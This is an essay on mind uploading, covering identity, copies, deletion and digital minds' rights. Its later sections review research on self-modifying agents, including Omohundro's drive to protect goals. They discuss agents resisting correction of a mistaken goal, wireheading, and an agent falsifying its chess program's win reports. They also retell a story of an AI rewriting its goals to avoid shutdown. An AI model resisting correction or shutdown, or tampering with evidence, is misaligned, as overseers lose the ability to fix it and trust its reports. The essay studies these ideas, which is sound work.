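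The type-based theory is the most generous. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, explains its appeal by noting that burning one copy of *Ulysses* does no harm to the novel, which exists in every other copy. But he points out that a novel needs a reader. Two people reading the same page at the same pace might have identical thoughts for a while, but they would still be two people. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, raises a logical problem for any theory that allows two future people to be you. If one of them has a headache and the other doesn't, they can't be the same individual. A defender can answer that a novel survives a misprint, but she would then have to say how many misprints make a different book, and people change far more in a decade than novels do between editions.

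Philosophers are divided on a closely related question, whether someone would survive a teleporter that destroyed the body and rebuilt it from new matter. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. A survey published in 2023 found 35% for survival and 40% for death.

People who work on preserving brains are more hopeful. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a questionnaire sent to 46 practitioners of biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. Of the 22 who replied, 16 (73%) at least leaned towards the view that an ideal emulation would be a genuine revival in which experience continued, including 13 who mostly or fully expected it. Five (23%) at least leaned against, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not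 be, and one was unsure. The researchers recruited through their own networks and a biostasis conference, so the result is weak evidence of what other scientists think, and each respondent accounts for almost five percentage points. Asking the uploads wouldn't settle the question either, because, as one respondent observed, a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would by definition remain enthusiastic.

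### Slow replacement and sudden copying

Chalmers gives one argument that a person would not survive a destructive scan and one that they would. In the first, a clinic scans a man called Dave without harming him. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and friends, while DigiDave wakes in a computer. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is not. But then it is hard to see why destroying BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave.

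In the second argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. He seems to survive each step, so he seems to survive them all. The same replacement could then take hours, or seconds, or happen all at once. If there is no speed at which he stops surviving, he also survives instant replacement, which is very close to a destructive scan. The two arguments have opposite conclusions, so at least one must fail. Chalmers's instincts favour survival, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan and thinks gradual replacement is the safest method.

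Weir challenges the second argument by imagining his brain being replaced with Lego. He thinks he could survive the replacement of 1% of it, since people survive comparable injuries, but he obviously couldn't survive the replacement of all of it. Unlike Lego, the circuits work, but that difference matters only if working in the same way is what keeps a person in existence, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

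The slow method may still deserve more trust. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who are optimistic about uploading, argue that speed can't matter because any cut-off would be arbitrary. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. If your car's parts are all replaced over many years, it's still your car, but if a garage replaces them all overnight, you have a different car. He thinks a thing lasts only if its later states are caused largely by its own earlier states, which is much truer of slow replacement than of building a new brain from a record.

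It isn't clear how much we can learn about people from cars. Whether a car is "the same car" may just be a matter of how we choose to talk, but most of us think more is at stake in whether we wake up. If Weber is right, though, this is bad news for anyone making plans, because all the current forecasts are about scanning.

### Does it matter whether it is you?

Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in these cases. On his theory, you remain the same person over time if your psychological continuity has not branched. Suppose a technician copies your mind onto Computer 1 and destroys your brain. On this theory, the upload is you. Now suppose she also copies your mind onto Computer 2. The two uploads are not identical to each other and have equal claims to be you, so neither is. Yet the first upload is exactly as it would have been without the second. "How can a double success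 be a failure?" Parfit asked. He concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, which you have with both uploads.

Weir argues that this creates a dilemma for transhumanists, who want technology to take people far beyond their present limits. They say we should want to become posthuman because we would escape death and enjoy what follows. This relies on the intuitive view that personal identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact, perhaps involving a soul. But they also say we can become posthuman because a person is only a pattern, which is a view like Parfit's. If the intuitive view is right, survival matters greatly, but nobody knows whether a soul would transfer to an upload. If the pattern view is right, an upload can be you, but Parfit argues that this matters much less than we supposed.

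Philosophers have tried to keep both the second view and full self-concern. Ernest Sosa imagines a man who loves cubes and learns that cubes just are six-sided solids with square faces. He shouldn't stop loving cubes, and Sosa thinks we shouldn't stop valuing survival when we learn what it consists of. Weir answers with someone who values amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, she can reasonably lose interest. David Lewis suggested that when a mind divides, two people were there all along, sharing one body until the split, so both survive. But if Computer 2 then breaks, one of them dies while someone continuous with him lives on, and Lewis conceded that in such cases a person can sensibly want only the continuity.

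Weir is right that the usual case for becoming posthuman relies on both views. But the second half of his dilemma applies to ordinary life too. If only memories, intentions and character connect you with the person who wakes in your bed tomorrow, a faithful upload would be connected to you just as closely. You would have less reason to dread death, and so less reason to pay for uploading, but no special reason to prefer staying in your brain.

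This view also changes what a value specification should protect. Weir notes that anyone who cares about continuity should favour enhancements that preserve a lot of it. For one person, that might mean keeping her memories of her husband, her half-finished book and her loyalty to her sister. A faithful scan would carry all of these over, and the danger would come from later enhancement. According to *Weak transhumanism*, Agar believes that radically enhanced people would find their old lives so boring and irrelevant that the change would effectively kill their past selves.

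### Ten years or a thousand

Someone who can't resolve these questions may still have to decide whether to upload. Suppose a woman can count on ten more years. A clinic offers her a scan that will give her 1,000 years as an upload if she survives it and kill her today if she doesn't. She puts her chance of surviving at 5%. Her expected remaining life is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 years with the scan and ten without it. If she wants to maximize her expected years, she should accept at any chance above 1%.

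The 5% combines three doubts. She might think it 50% likely that the scan captures everything it needs to, 50% likely that such an upload would be conscious, and 20% likely that a conscious upload would be her (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05). Engineers can reduce the first doubt by practising on animals, but practice won't reduce the other two. If silicon can't be conscious, the procedure will fail for every customer, even though every upload will report that it went well.

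She might also value the first ten years more than ten years in the tenth century of her life, a preference that expected years leave out. If the value of a life grows with the square root of its length, ten years are worth about 3.2 and the gamble about 1.6, so she should refuse unless her chance of surviving is above 10%.

Or she could live her ten years first and have the scan at the end. At the same 5% chance, that gives her 60 expected years, so waiting is better unless it lowers her chance below 4%. Dementia could lower it that far, and so could the law, because preservation currently can't begin until after legal death, when the brain has started to deteriorate.

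Agar thinks that most people offered an upload should refuse, because they won't be short of time. He expects that before uploading works, medicine will be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Anyone who uploaded would then be giving up a very long and healthy biological life. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument for betting on God, and applies it even to someone who is 80% sure that computers can think.

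If uploading carries a 20% risk of death and no other drawbacks, it is the better bet when the uploaded life is worth more than 1.25 times the biological one. So Agar needs to show that it would not be worth that much more. He points out that most of us would take a one-in-ten chance of $1 million over a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though the expected winnings are equal, because the first million buys most of what we want. Similarly, moderate enhancements would let people live longer, shake off disease and learn languages easily, and few of us have desires that only an uploaded mind could satisfy. Far greater powers might even make life worse by our present standards, if they made us stop caring about the people and causes we love.

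Agar had earlier suggested that any chance of Searle being right was enough reason not to upload. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objected that nobody could live by that rule, because too many actions, such as crossing the road, carry some risk of death. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded this and argued instead that the risk is large enough to matter, because we should take seriously the possibility that informed opponents are right. For example, he is fairly sure that everything is physical, but wouldn't bet his life on it for a small sum of money. Philosophical Disquisitions complains that this bet only restates the wager. The bet is also a poor match for the wager, since someone who won't risk his life for a small sum might still risk it for several thousand years of life.

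Levy's other, stronger reply is that gains that look superfluous to us may look attractive to people who already have the moderate enhancements, much as $1 million looks small to a billionaire. Agar answers that we have to choose before we acquire such tastes. But his own argument concerns people who already have the moderate enhancements, so their tastes are the relevant ones. Agar makes an exception for the terminally ill, who have little to lose, so the wager gives only healthy people a reason to wait, and only as long as biological medicine provides the moderate enhancements.

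### Is a hundred times the same life worth more?

If the procedure works once, the resulting upload is easy to run again. Suppose an upload's life is worth 5 units and an operator runs it as 100 identical copies. The total value might be 500 units, because there are 100 good lives, or it might still be 5, because every copy lives the same life.

Kent's *Replication Ethics* (2019) uses a thought experiment to isolate the question of how to count copies. Alice, Bob and many others are 21 and terminally ill, and there is just enough time to scan their brains. We can simulate either Alice's future life *N* times or the future lives of *N* different people once each. Every life would be equally good and would take place in a sealed simulation with a rich society, so nobody outside would benefit. Each run of Alice receives the same inputs, so she has the same thoughts every time and never learns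 about the other runs. Kent sees no reason to care whether the runs happen at once or one after another, but he thinks it may matter whether they are all of Alice or of different people.

He distinguishes simple addition from two other positions. "Replication inferiority" means *N* Alices are worth less than *N* different people, and "replication futility" means they are worth no more than one Alice. Calculating a total under inferiority requires a discount rate, so the table uses an assumed rate at which each extra copy adds 10% less than the one before.

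| Rule | 100 identical copies | 100 different lives |
|---|---|---|
| Values add up | 500 | 500 |
| Each copy adds 10% less | about 50 | 500 |
| Only the first copy counts | 5 | 500 |

Adding up values gives an odd result once costs are included, though the problem doesn't show in the table, where the two columns match. Suppose a scan costs 9 and each run costs 1. A budget of 1,000 would pay for either 100 different people, worth 500 in total, or 991 runs of Alice, worth 4,955. Anyone who adds up values should therefore choose the runs of Alice and leave Bob and the others to die.

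Kent finds it hard to believe that creating a billion identical Alices is as good as creating a billion different people. He also doubts he would be very grateful for a promise to replay a year of his life in isolated copies. And there may be no clear fact about how many copies exist. If we split every wire lengthwise in a computer running Alice, it is hard to say whether one Alice has become two.

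But the idea that only the first copy counts looks much less plausible when the life is bad. Suppose Alice's simulation is agony from beginning to end. If repetition adds nothing, then someone who has run it once does no further harm by running it 99 more times. Most people would want him to stop. One explanation is that Kent's intuition is about what makes a universe interesting, while the objection to agony is about what happens to the one who suffers. If value lies in how each life goes for whoever lives it, we should probably add up the value of every run, provided each really has its own experiences. Someone who instead values the collection of lives as a whole can reasonably prefer variety.

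A rule against counting identical copies would also be easy to evade. An AI told to maximise good lives without counting duplicates could change the shade of one pixel in each Alice's vision. Kent argues that nearly identical lives must count almost like identical ones, so the rule needs a measure of how different two lives are. Such a measure is dangerous because someone could use it to claim that certain groups of living people are all alike and so worth less. Kent suggests treating any two existing humans as infinitely far apart. Copies that hold different jobs and make different friends would soon need the same protection, but nobody has said how soon.

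### Minds that do more with less

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes nine ways in which digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans can. One is mass copying, and another is needing fewer resources to live. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A fast mind could also fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year, and designers could give digital minds intense pleasures that never wear off.

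Theories of wellbeing differ on which minds would be best off. On desire theories, a mind could do very well by wanting only that at least fourteen stars exist, which is already true. The last section's test for trivial desires was whether the earlier self would have endorsed them, but a newly built mind has no earlier self. On an objective list theory, the best-off mind might be one with tireless motivation and hundreds of deep friendships.

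A utilitarian who wants the greatest total wellbeing should hand over all resources to such minds, even if humanity dies out. People can avoid that conclusion by holding that we have duties to those who exist but no duty to create happy newcomers. This would excuse us from making super-beneficiaries, but not from treating them fairly once they exist. People can also hold that communities may favour their own members. Shulman and Bostrom warn that similar reasoning has often been used to excuse oppression, and that it would not justify excluding digital minds who were already our colleagues and assistants.

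"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" favors a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. This would give utilitarians almost everything they want, and humans would also do very well if digital minds made the world rich enough. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be 100 times everything humans have now. But if it grew only a thousandfold, humans would have to live on a tenth of what they have now, so human negotiators should probably ask for a guaranteed minimum as well as a percentage.

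### Votes, property and inheritance

Copying would also disrupt institutions that allocate votes or benefits per person. Suppose 400 citizens support a law and 600 oppose it. If one supporter makes 250 copies of herself, the law passes by 650 to 600. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. They argue that this needn't discriminate against digital minds, because we would surely do the same if humans could duplicate themselves. Welfare payments raise the same problem. Copying could push down wages, and an equal basic income for every mind could fall below what a human needs to eat. Shulman and Bostrom compare the welfare problem to a world where anyone could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, and suggest that the law might require a deposit to support each new mind or set a quota.

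*3. Uploading*, an essay in an online series on AI and ethics, proposes that an upload and all its copies should share one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. The shared vote makes sense, since it assumes only that nobody should gain power by copying herself. Shared moral worth is much harder to defend, because torturing one of 100 copies would count for a hundredth as much as torturing someone who had never been copied, even though it would hurt just as much. Even the shared vote may come to seem unfair after thirty years, when the copies have different families and opinions but each still has a hundredth of a vote.

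Property law would have to decide whether an upload is the same person as the original, or find a way to avoid the question. If an upload is the same person as the patient whose brain the scan destroyed, she keeps her house and her debts, and her children inherit nothing. If she is someone new, the children get the house and she starts life with no money, even though she remembers buying the house. When the original survives, Chalmers finds it natural that BioDave, the biological original, keeps the possessions and friends. But if Dave survives equally as both, DigiDave, the upload, has a good claim to half.

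An agreement made before the scan would help, because both successors would remember signing it. But if Dave was sure he would wake up as BioDave, he might happily sign everything over to BioDave, so a court should be wary of very lopsided terms. A fair default might divide the money equally and give each copy enough to survive. No court could divide a marriage, and Dave's wife would have to be free to choose one of them, both or neither.

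### Deleting a copy

Suppose an upload copies herself at nine o'clock so that the copy can answer her letters, then deletes the copy at ten. McKenzie and colleagues report that some supporters of emulation believe a copy immediately becomes a distinct person, so deleting it is a death. Others think identity consists mainly in memories, so deleting a copy may be acceptable as long as the memories persist somewhere. On that view, the copy's hour is like the time a patient forgets after sedation.

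The comparison with sedation works well for the woman who made the copy, since she loses only the memory of some letters. It works less well for the copy, because a sedated patient wakes up and carries on, but nobody will carry on from what the copy is thinking at ten o'clock. Still, almost everything the copy cares about will survive in someone who shares all of her past except the last hour. If that is what matters, as Parfit held, the loss is small at first and grows as the two diverge. If the copy had lived her own life for ten years and married, deleting her would be very hard to distinguish from killing. Merging her memories into the other upload first would reduce the loss, if anyone learned how to do it.

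Consent helps less than it appears to. The copy remembers agreeing to the plan at nine, when she expected to be around in some form at eleven. If she changes her mind at five to ten, someone has to decide whether her earlier promise binds her. We don't hold people to promises to die, so anyone who thinks the copy is a separate person should let her break this one. A court could enforce the promise only by ruling that the copy and the original are still one person, who can give up an hour of her own life.

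Shulman and Bostrom expect the problem to grow, because an owner could erase an outdated mind and immediately run a newer one on the same hardware. Many such minds might last only an afternoon, though they would be mature adults who could live for centuries. If death is bad because of the future it takes away, each deletion would be as bad as the death of a healthy young person, and keeping a backup that nobody runs would not make it better.

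## Would an agent that can rewrite its goals keep them?

A faithful upload would start with all the values of the person it came from and would be able to delete any of them. Some AI theorists think a sufficiently intelligent mind would never want to, because it would protect its final values above all else. If they are right, uploads may need less protection from themselves than one might fear. But the argument applies only to minds that judge their future by the values they hold now.

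### The case for leaving goals alone

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain tendencies, including a tendency to protect their goals, unless someone deliberately counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his conference talk on the subject, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them, it will spend its future working against what it wants now. An agent that foresees this and decides by its current goals will refuse. The same reasoning applies to other goals, because whatever someone wants is more likely to happen if their future self still wants it.

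An agent can have reason to resist a new goal even if it would keep its old one. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It would resist an edit that made it enjoy checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Bostrom calls an agent's tendency to keep its goals "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It covers only final goals, since any sensible agent drops a plan that isn't working. He thinks it may be more basic than survival for software, because a mind that can copy itself has little reason to care which copy survives, as long as something with its goals does.

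### Three ways to judge one's own future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

At each time step *t* in their model, the agent chooses an action and the utility function *u*ₜ₊₁ that it will have at the next step. It may pick any utility function, including its current one, which means making no edit. The agent then receives an observation from the world. The utility function gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1. The agent discounts later scores, multiplying the next step's score by γ, the one after by γ², and so on, where γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent that scores *c* at every step therefore gets *c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − γ) in total, and no agent can get more than 1/(1 − γ).

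A policy is the rule an agent uses to make its next choice, given the history so far. Changing the agent's utility function affects the world only by changing its policy. The three agents differ in which utility function they use to score the future and which policy they expect to follow in it. In the table, *h*ₖ is the history of the world up to step *k*, E is the expected value, and the sum runs over every step from *t* onwards.

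| Agent | How it values the future | Policy it expects to act |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ)], scored by its future goals | Present or edited, with the same result |
| Ignorant | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)], scored by its present goals | Present |
| Realistic | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)], scored by its present goals | Edited |

Theorem 14 concerns the hedonistic agent. Let *u*′ be a utility function that gives every history a score of 1, and let π′ be the policy of installing *u*′ at every step. Then for any policy π and any history *h*, *V*(π, *h*) ≤ *V*(π′, *h*) = 1/(1 − γ), where *V* is the hedonistic value. This holds because no utility function can give more than 1 per step, and *u*′ always gives 1, whatever the agent does in the world.

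Suppose two policies π and π̃ for the ignorant agent differ only in the edit they make after *h*. By Theorem 15, *V*(π, *h*) = *V*(π̃, *h*), where *V* is now the ignorant value. The agent calculates this value by forecasting what will happen and scoring it, and the edit affects neither the forecast nor the score. The agent is therefore indifferent to editing itself and could wreck itself by accident.

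The reassuring result is Theorem 16, which uses *Q*₁(*h*, *a*), the expected value of making choice *a* after history *h*, judged realistically and by the agent's original utility function. If the agent's first policy π₁ is the best possible by this standard, then every later policy πₜ that it adopts satisfies *Q*₁(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = *Q*₁(*h*, π₁(*h*)) for every history that its own choices can lead to. This means that its later selves choose just as well, by the original goal, as its first self would have.

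The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen well so far and is considering a successor that would choose badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation at least a small chance, this successor is worth strictly less than π₁, which the agent could install instead. An agent that is choosing well therefore never picks it. The next agent also chooses well, and the same reasoning applies to its choice of successor.

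So a realistic agent may still edit itself, for example to run faster, as long as the edit does not set back its original goal. Everitt and colleagues admit it is nearly tautological that such an agent performs well by that goal. The theorem is more useful for showing that no sequence of edits, however long, will lead the agent away from that goal.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) had earlier proved a similar result, but only for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. The ignorant agent is always exactly indifferent between changing and staying the same. It would be safe if it broke every tie in favour of staying the same, but its calculations give it no reason to do so. Theorem 16 holds without such a rule.

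### A chess player with a bug

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorems with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. Because of a bug in the program, if the agent types a certain command instead of a move, its utility function becomes "always satisfied", which gives every outcome a score of 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and ignore the first step. Playing well earns the agent an average of 0.6 per step, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. After the edit, it no longer cares which moves it makes, so by its old goal it earns 0.1 per step, worth 1. By its new goal it earns 1 per step, worth 10.

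| Agent | Expects if it leaves its goal alone | Expects if it edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Edits |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

The 10 and the 1 both refer to the same future, in which a contented agent plays terrible chess. The ignorant agent's second 6 is a mistake, because the agent expects to keep playing well after it has stopped caring.

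An upload could reason in any of these ways about an edit that would leave it content whether or not its daughter ever telephoned. A hedonistic upload would accept the edit. A realistic one would refuse because it can see that it would stop caring about the calls. An ignorant one might accept, believing that it would keep ringing her every Sunday.

After such an edit, the chess agent might let anyone switch it off, since it would score the same either way. Everitt and colleagues worry more about a version that could be hard to stop because its only goal is to survive so it can keep its perfect score.

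The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with evidence. A realistic agent won't change what it wants, but it might, for instance, alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Similarly, an upload that refused to edit its love for its daughter could still arrange to receive false reports that she was thriving. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes defining the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of the signals it receives. He compares this to his concern for his dogs, which he believes are resting in the kitchen although he can't see or hear them.

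An agent with a goal of this kind usually needs accurate evidence. In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent has to match a switch that it can predict on three steps out of four. It guesses on the fourth, so it expects to be right 87.5% of the time. If it fed itself false signals, it would lose track of the switch and be right only 50% of the time. But if the switch followed a pattern with no randomness, an agent that had learned the pattern would lose nothing if it stopped observing the switch.

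### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

None of this explains why a mind ought to be realistic. The usual answer is that rationality requires it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Keeping a goal seems to be a very suitable means of achieving it.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, disagree. In one of their examples, as simplified by a critic in an online discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. The three philosophers conclude that she never fails to achieve a goal she has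 at the time.

The critic replies that Marian went wrong when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knowingly gave up something she needed to get one. Southan answers that the failure occurs only later, when she no longer cares about the wall.

The critic is right if Marian wants a blue wall. If she wants only to avoid failing at whatever goals she has at the time, dropping a goal is as good as achieving it. People sometimes treat resolutions this way and feel relieved to abandon them. But most of our deeper goals are about the world. Someone who buys life insurance wants her children to have the money after she dies, when she will have no goals at all.

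Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and argues only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid giving it up. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the dispute depends on how a mind evaluates its future. A mind that scores every later moment by the goals it has today will protect them, while one that scores each moment by the goals it will have then will want goals that are easy to satisfy. Both could be excellent at choosing means, so we couldn't tell from an upload's intelligence which way it decides. We would need to find that out before giving it the power to edit its goals.

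### Agents that make mistakes

People don't obviously have a utility function to protect. Omohundro thinks that any self-improving system will end up with one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel and never be better off. But Bostrom observes that an agent may lose little by keeping its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who exploits them. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the transfer of agency to AI, objects that the argument for such drives presupposes either a disposition to self-preservation or a fixed final goal with an explicit utility function.

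This gap is serious for uploads. A woman who loves her work and hates being away from her children has probably never decided how many evenings at home a promotion is worth. To become a realistic agent in the formal sense, her upload would have to settle thousands of such questions. Settling them would be a self-modification, perhaps the largest it ever made, and it would have no earlier utility function to judge the result by. Bostrom also notes that we often don't know exactly what our final goals are, so what looks like a change in them may be a discovery of what they already were.

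Another problem is that the model assumes the agent knows which actions will edit it and what each edit will do. An upload that deleted its loneliness without foreseeing the effect on its friendships would be an ignorant agent in that respect, even if it cared about the right things. Many artificial learners don't fit the model either. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), systems that learn which actions bring reward without modelling the future don't judge possible futures by their current goals. Others, such as those that use Q-learning, a common method, fail to predict how an edit would change their later behaviour.

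Even an agent with a definite utility function and full foresight may not always choose the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose first choice may fall short of the best possible by up to a small amount ε. They proved that by step *t* the expected loss from that point on can be as large as

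min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ at 0.9, as in the chess example, an agent can earn at most 10. If ε is 0.1, or 1% of that maximum, the possible loss is about 1 after 22 steps and 10 after 44, which is everything the agent could have earned.

The reason is the discounting. A loss of 10 that begins 44 steps later counts for only about 0.1 at the start, so an agent that may overlook a loss of 0.1 today may also overlook its future self becoming useless. An agent that starts each step within 0.1 of the best choice stays within 0.1 if it can't modify itself, but if it can, it can hand control to a successor that has no such limit.

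Mistakes about facts or values have a different effect. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, the loss is never more than 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long the agent runs. The agent still makes the best choice according to that utility function, so it never picks a successor that it expects to do worse.

Tětek and colleagues calculated the worst case, and an ordinary agent that made occasional small errors might do much better. Someone who cared 100 times less about events 44 steps away would also have no reason to object. But few people who hope to live for a thousand years would say they care so little about most of those years. Anyone who plans that far ahead with a strong bias towards the present has reason to be wary of edits that do their harm late, as well as changes too gradual to notice.

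### Keeping the wrong goal

If an upload does turn out to be a realistic agent, with a clear utility function and good foresight, it will protect whatever goals it has, including any introduced by mistake. Bostrom warns that a person's values could easily become corrupted during uploading or later enhancement. If a fault in the scan removed a man's affection for his sister, the upload would have no reason of its own to want it back. It might even resist the repair, since time spent with her would take time from things it does care about. Everitt and colleagues point out the same problem for AI designers, who may find that a system won't let them correct a badly chosen goal.

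A mind that is still learning what it values faces a subtler difficulty. Suppose an upload thinks it would enjoy a solitary life of study. It could test this by spending a year among friends, and it thinks there is a 40% chance that the year would make it prefer company. Suppose also that the life that fits its goal is worth 10, the other is worth 0, and the trial year itself has no downside.

If its goal is simply to study alone, skipping the trial is worth 10. The trial is worth only 6, because 40% of the time it would produce a successor who neglects the books. The upload will refuse, and if anything in its makeup might change its mind anyway, it has a reason to remove it. Everitt and colleagues make this point about AI systems whose utility functions change as they learn. A realistic one would want to turn itself into a system that has stopped learning. (It may also want to stop exploring,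 since trying out unpromising actions usually costs something by its present estimates.)

Now suppose that the upload's goal is to live whichever life it would prefer after learning more. Without the trial, it would choose solitude and be right 60% of the time, for an expected value of 6. With the trial, it would know which life it prefers, for an expected value of 10. The chances are the same as before, but the upload now wants to learn. Hibbard describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey that works this way. The agent has a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability, and revises the probabilities as it gets evidence, so it can change its mind about what is valuable without changing its goal.

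This seems much closer to how thoughtful people treat their own values, but the problem now lies in the rule for learning. If the rule counted the enthusiasm an edit produces as evidence for the edit, the upload would approve almost any edit, and it would defend the rule as stubbornly as the solitary scholar defends his solitude.

### When changing a goal serves it

Omohundro listed three exceptions to his argument. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own goals. It might delete part of its utility function to save storage. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show it to others so that they take its threats seriously. Bostrom's list is similar, but adds that an agent might change its goals to satisfy other people's preferences about what it wants.

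Omohundro thought the first exception obscure, and his example is odd. He describes an agent whose goal is for the utility function stored inside it to have the value zero. But people commonly have goals about their own goals. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake once it arrives. She may already want to become a person who cares about someone in that way. The theorem doesn't cover her, because a utility function in the formal model can't assign value to an edit for its own sake.

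An upload can decide whether to delete a goal to save storage by comparing the goal's expected value with the value of the storage it uses. Suppose an upload in a virtual world without snow has a passion for sledging, and storing it for a lifetime uses space worth 1 unit of value. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the upload will ever find a snowy hill, where the passion would be worth 500, keeping it has an expected value of 0.5, so the upload should delete it. This answer depends heavily on the estimated chance of finding a hill, and an upload that has deleted its love of sledging won't look for one.

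The social exceptions probably matter most, since uploads would be able to show one another their code. Suppose an uploaded scientist cares only about her research, and a colleague offers to share a laboratory. The partnership would be worth 8 to her research if both kept to the agreement, but she could get 10 by leaving early with the results. The colleague can see from her code that she would leave, so the colleague withdraws the offer and she works alone for 3. If she edits herself to value keeping her promises for its own sake, the colleague will go ahead and she will get 8, so the edit serves her original goal.

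Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that in cases like hers the edit is itself part of the best course of action, because others respond to the goals they can see. Promising to stay, and then staying, would not have the same effect, since others could still see her unedited goals. They name three conditions that most such cases will meet: the agent expects to do better by its old goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe what it wants. Everitt and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that the world's responses don't depend on the agent's edits. That assumption is reasonable for a chess program, but not for a society of minds that can inspect each other.

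A commitment can even require an agent to become worse at reasoning. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. He tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore wants them killed. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit called this "rational irrationality", because it was rational for the man to make himself act irrationally.

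Unlike Parfit's drug, which wears off, an edit to an agent's goals can be permanent. Miller and colleagues tell a story about an AI that wants only to make paperclips. To stop its nervous programmers from switching it off, it rewrites its goals so that it truly cares about their welfare, and later about everyone's. By the time it is powerful enough to ignore them, it no longer wants to. It even searches its code for hidden mechanisms that might restore its old goal, because it now protects its new goals as it once protected the old one. The scientist should expect the same of herself. If her colleague later becomes a tyrant, she may find that she doesn't want to break her promise. She could write an exception into the edit beforehand, but the colleague would read that too, and might trust her less.

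Some of these bargains are close to extortion. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products sincerely, and that a defeated one would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed. An upload that couldn't pay for its computer time might agree to love a brand of soup, and if the alternative was deletion, it would be right to agree by its present values. But nobody could offer it this bargain if it couldn't edit those values.

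## How can values change in steps that each look harmless?

An upload could refuse every such bargain and still end up with values it would once have rejected. This is value drift, a change in an agent's final values that it did not choose or would not have approved beforehand. It could happen because an edit to one part of the mind disrupted another, because many small edits added up, or because the upload learned something that left an old value with nothing to refer to. Each step could look like an improvement.

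### Brains are hard to upgrade

Yudkowsky argues in *Growing Up Is Hard*, one of his Fun Theory essays, that human brains tolerate very little tinkering. Every part evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so changing one part changes the conditions in which all the others work.

Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Children with it are extremely sociable and lack the usual fear of strange adults. They often speak early and in complex sentences, though some never learn basic arithmetic. Yudkowsky follows an explanation by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. In these children, the back of the cortex is unusually small, while the frontal lobes, which do much of the brain's social processing, are close to normal size. Frontal signals that direct attention to people therefore have less competition, and the child becomes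 friendlier even though nothing has strengthened friendliness directly.

An upload that enlarged its frontal lobes to plan better would shift the same balance from the other side, and might come to trust everybody even as its planning improved.

One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people with the syndrome talk well because talking is the one mental skill they can practise, but conceded that this doesn't explain why they don't fear strangers. Another said that the language of people with the syndrome is less impressive than it sounds, since they make certain grammatical errors and learn new languages no faster than anyone else. So the syndrome is better evidence that a change in proportions can alter what someone wants than that such a change can add a talent.

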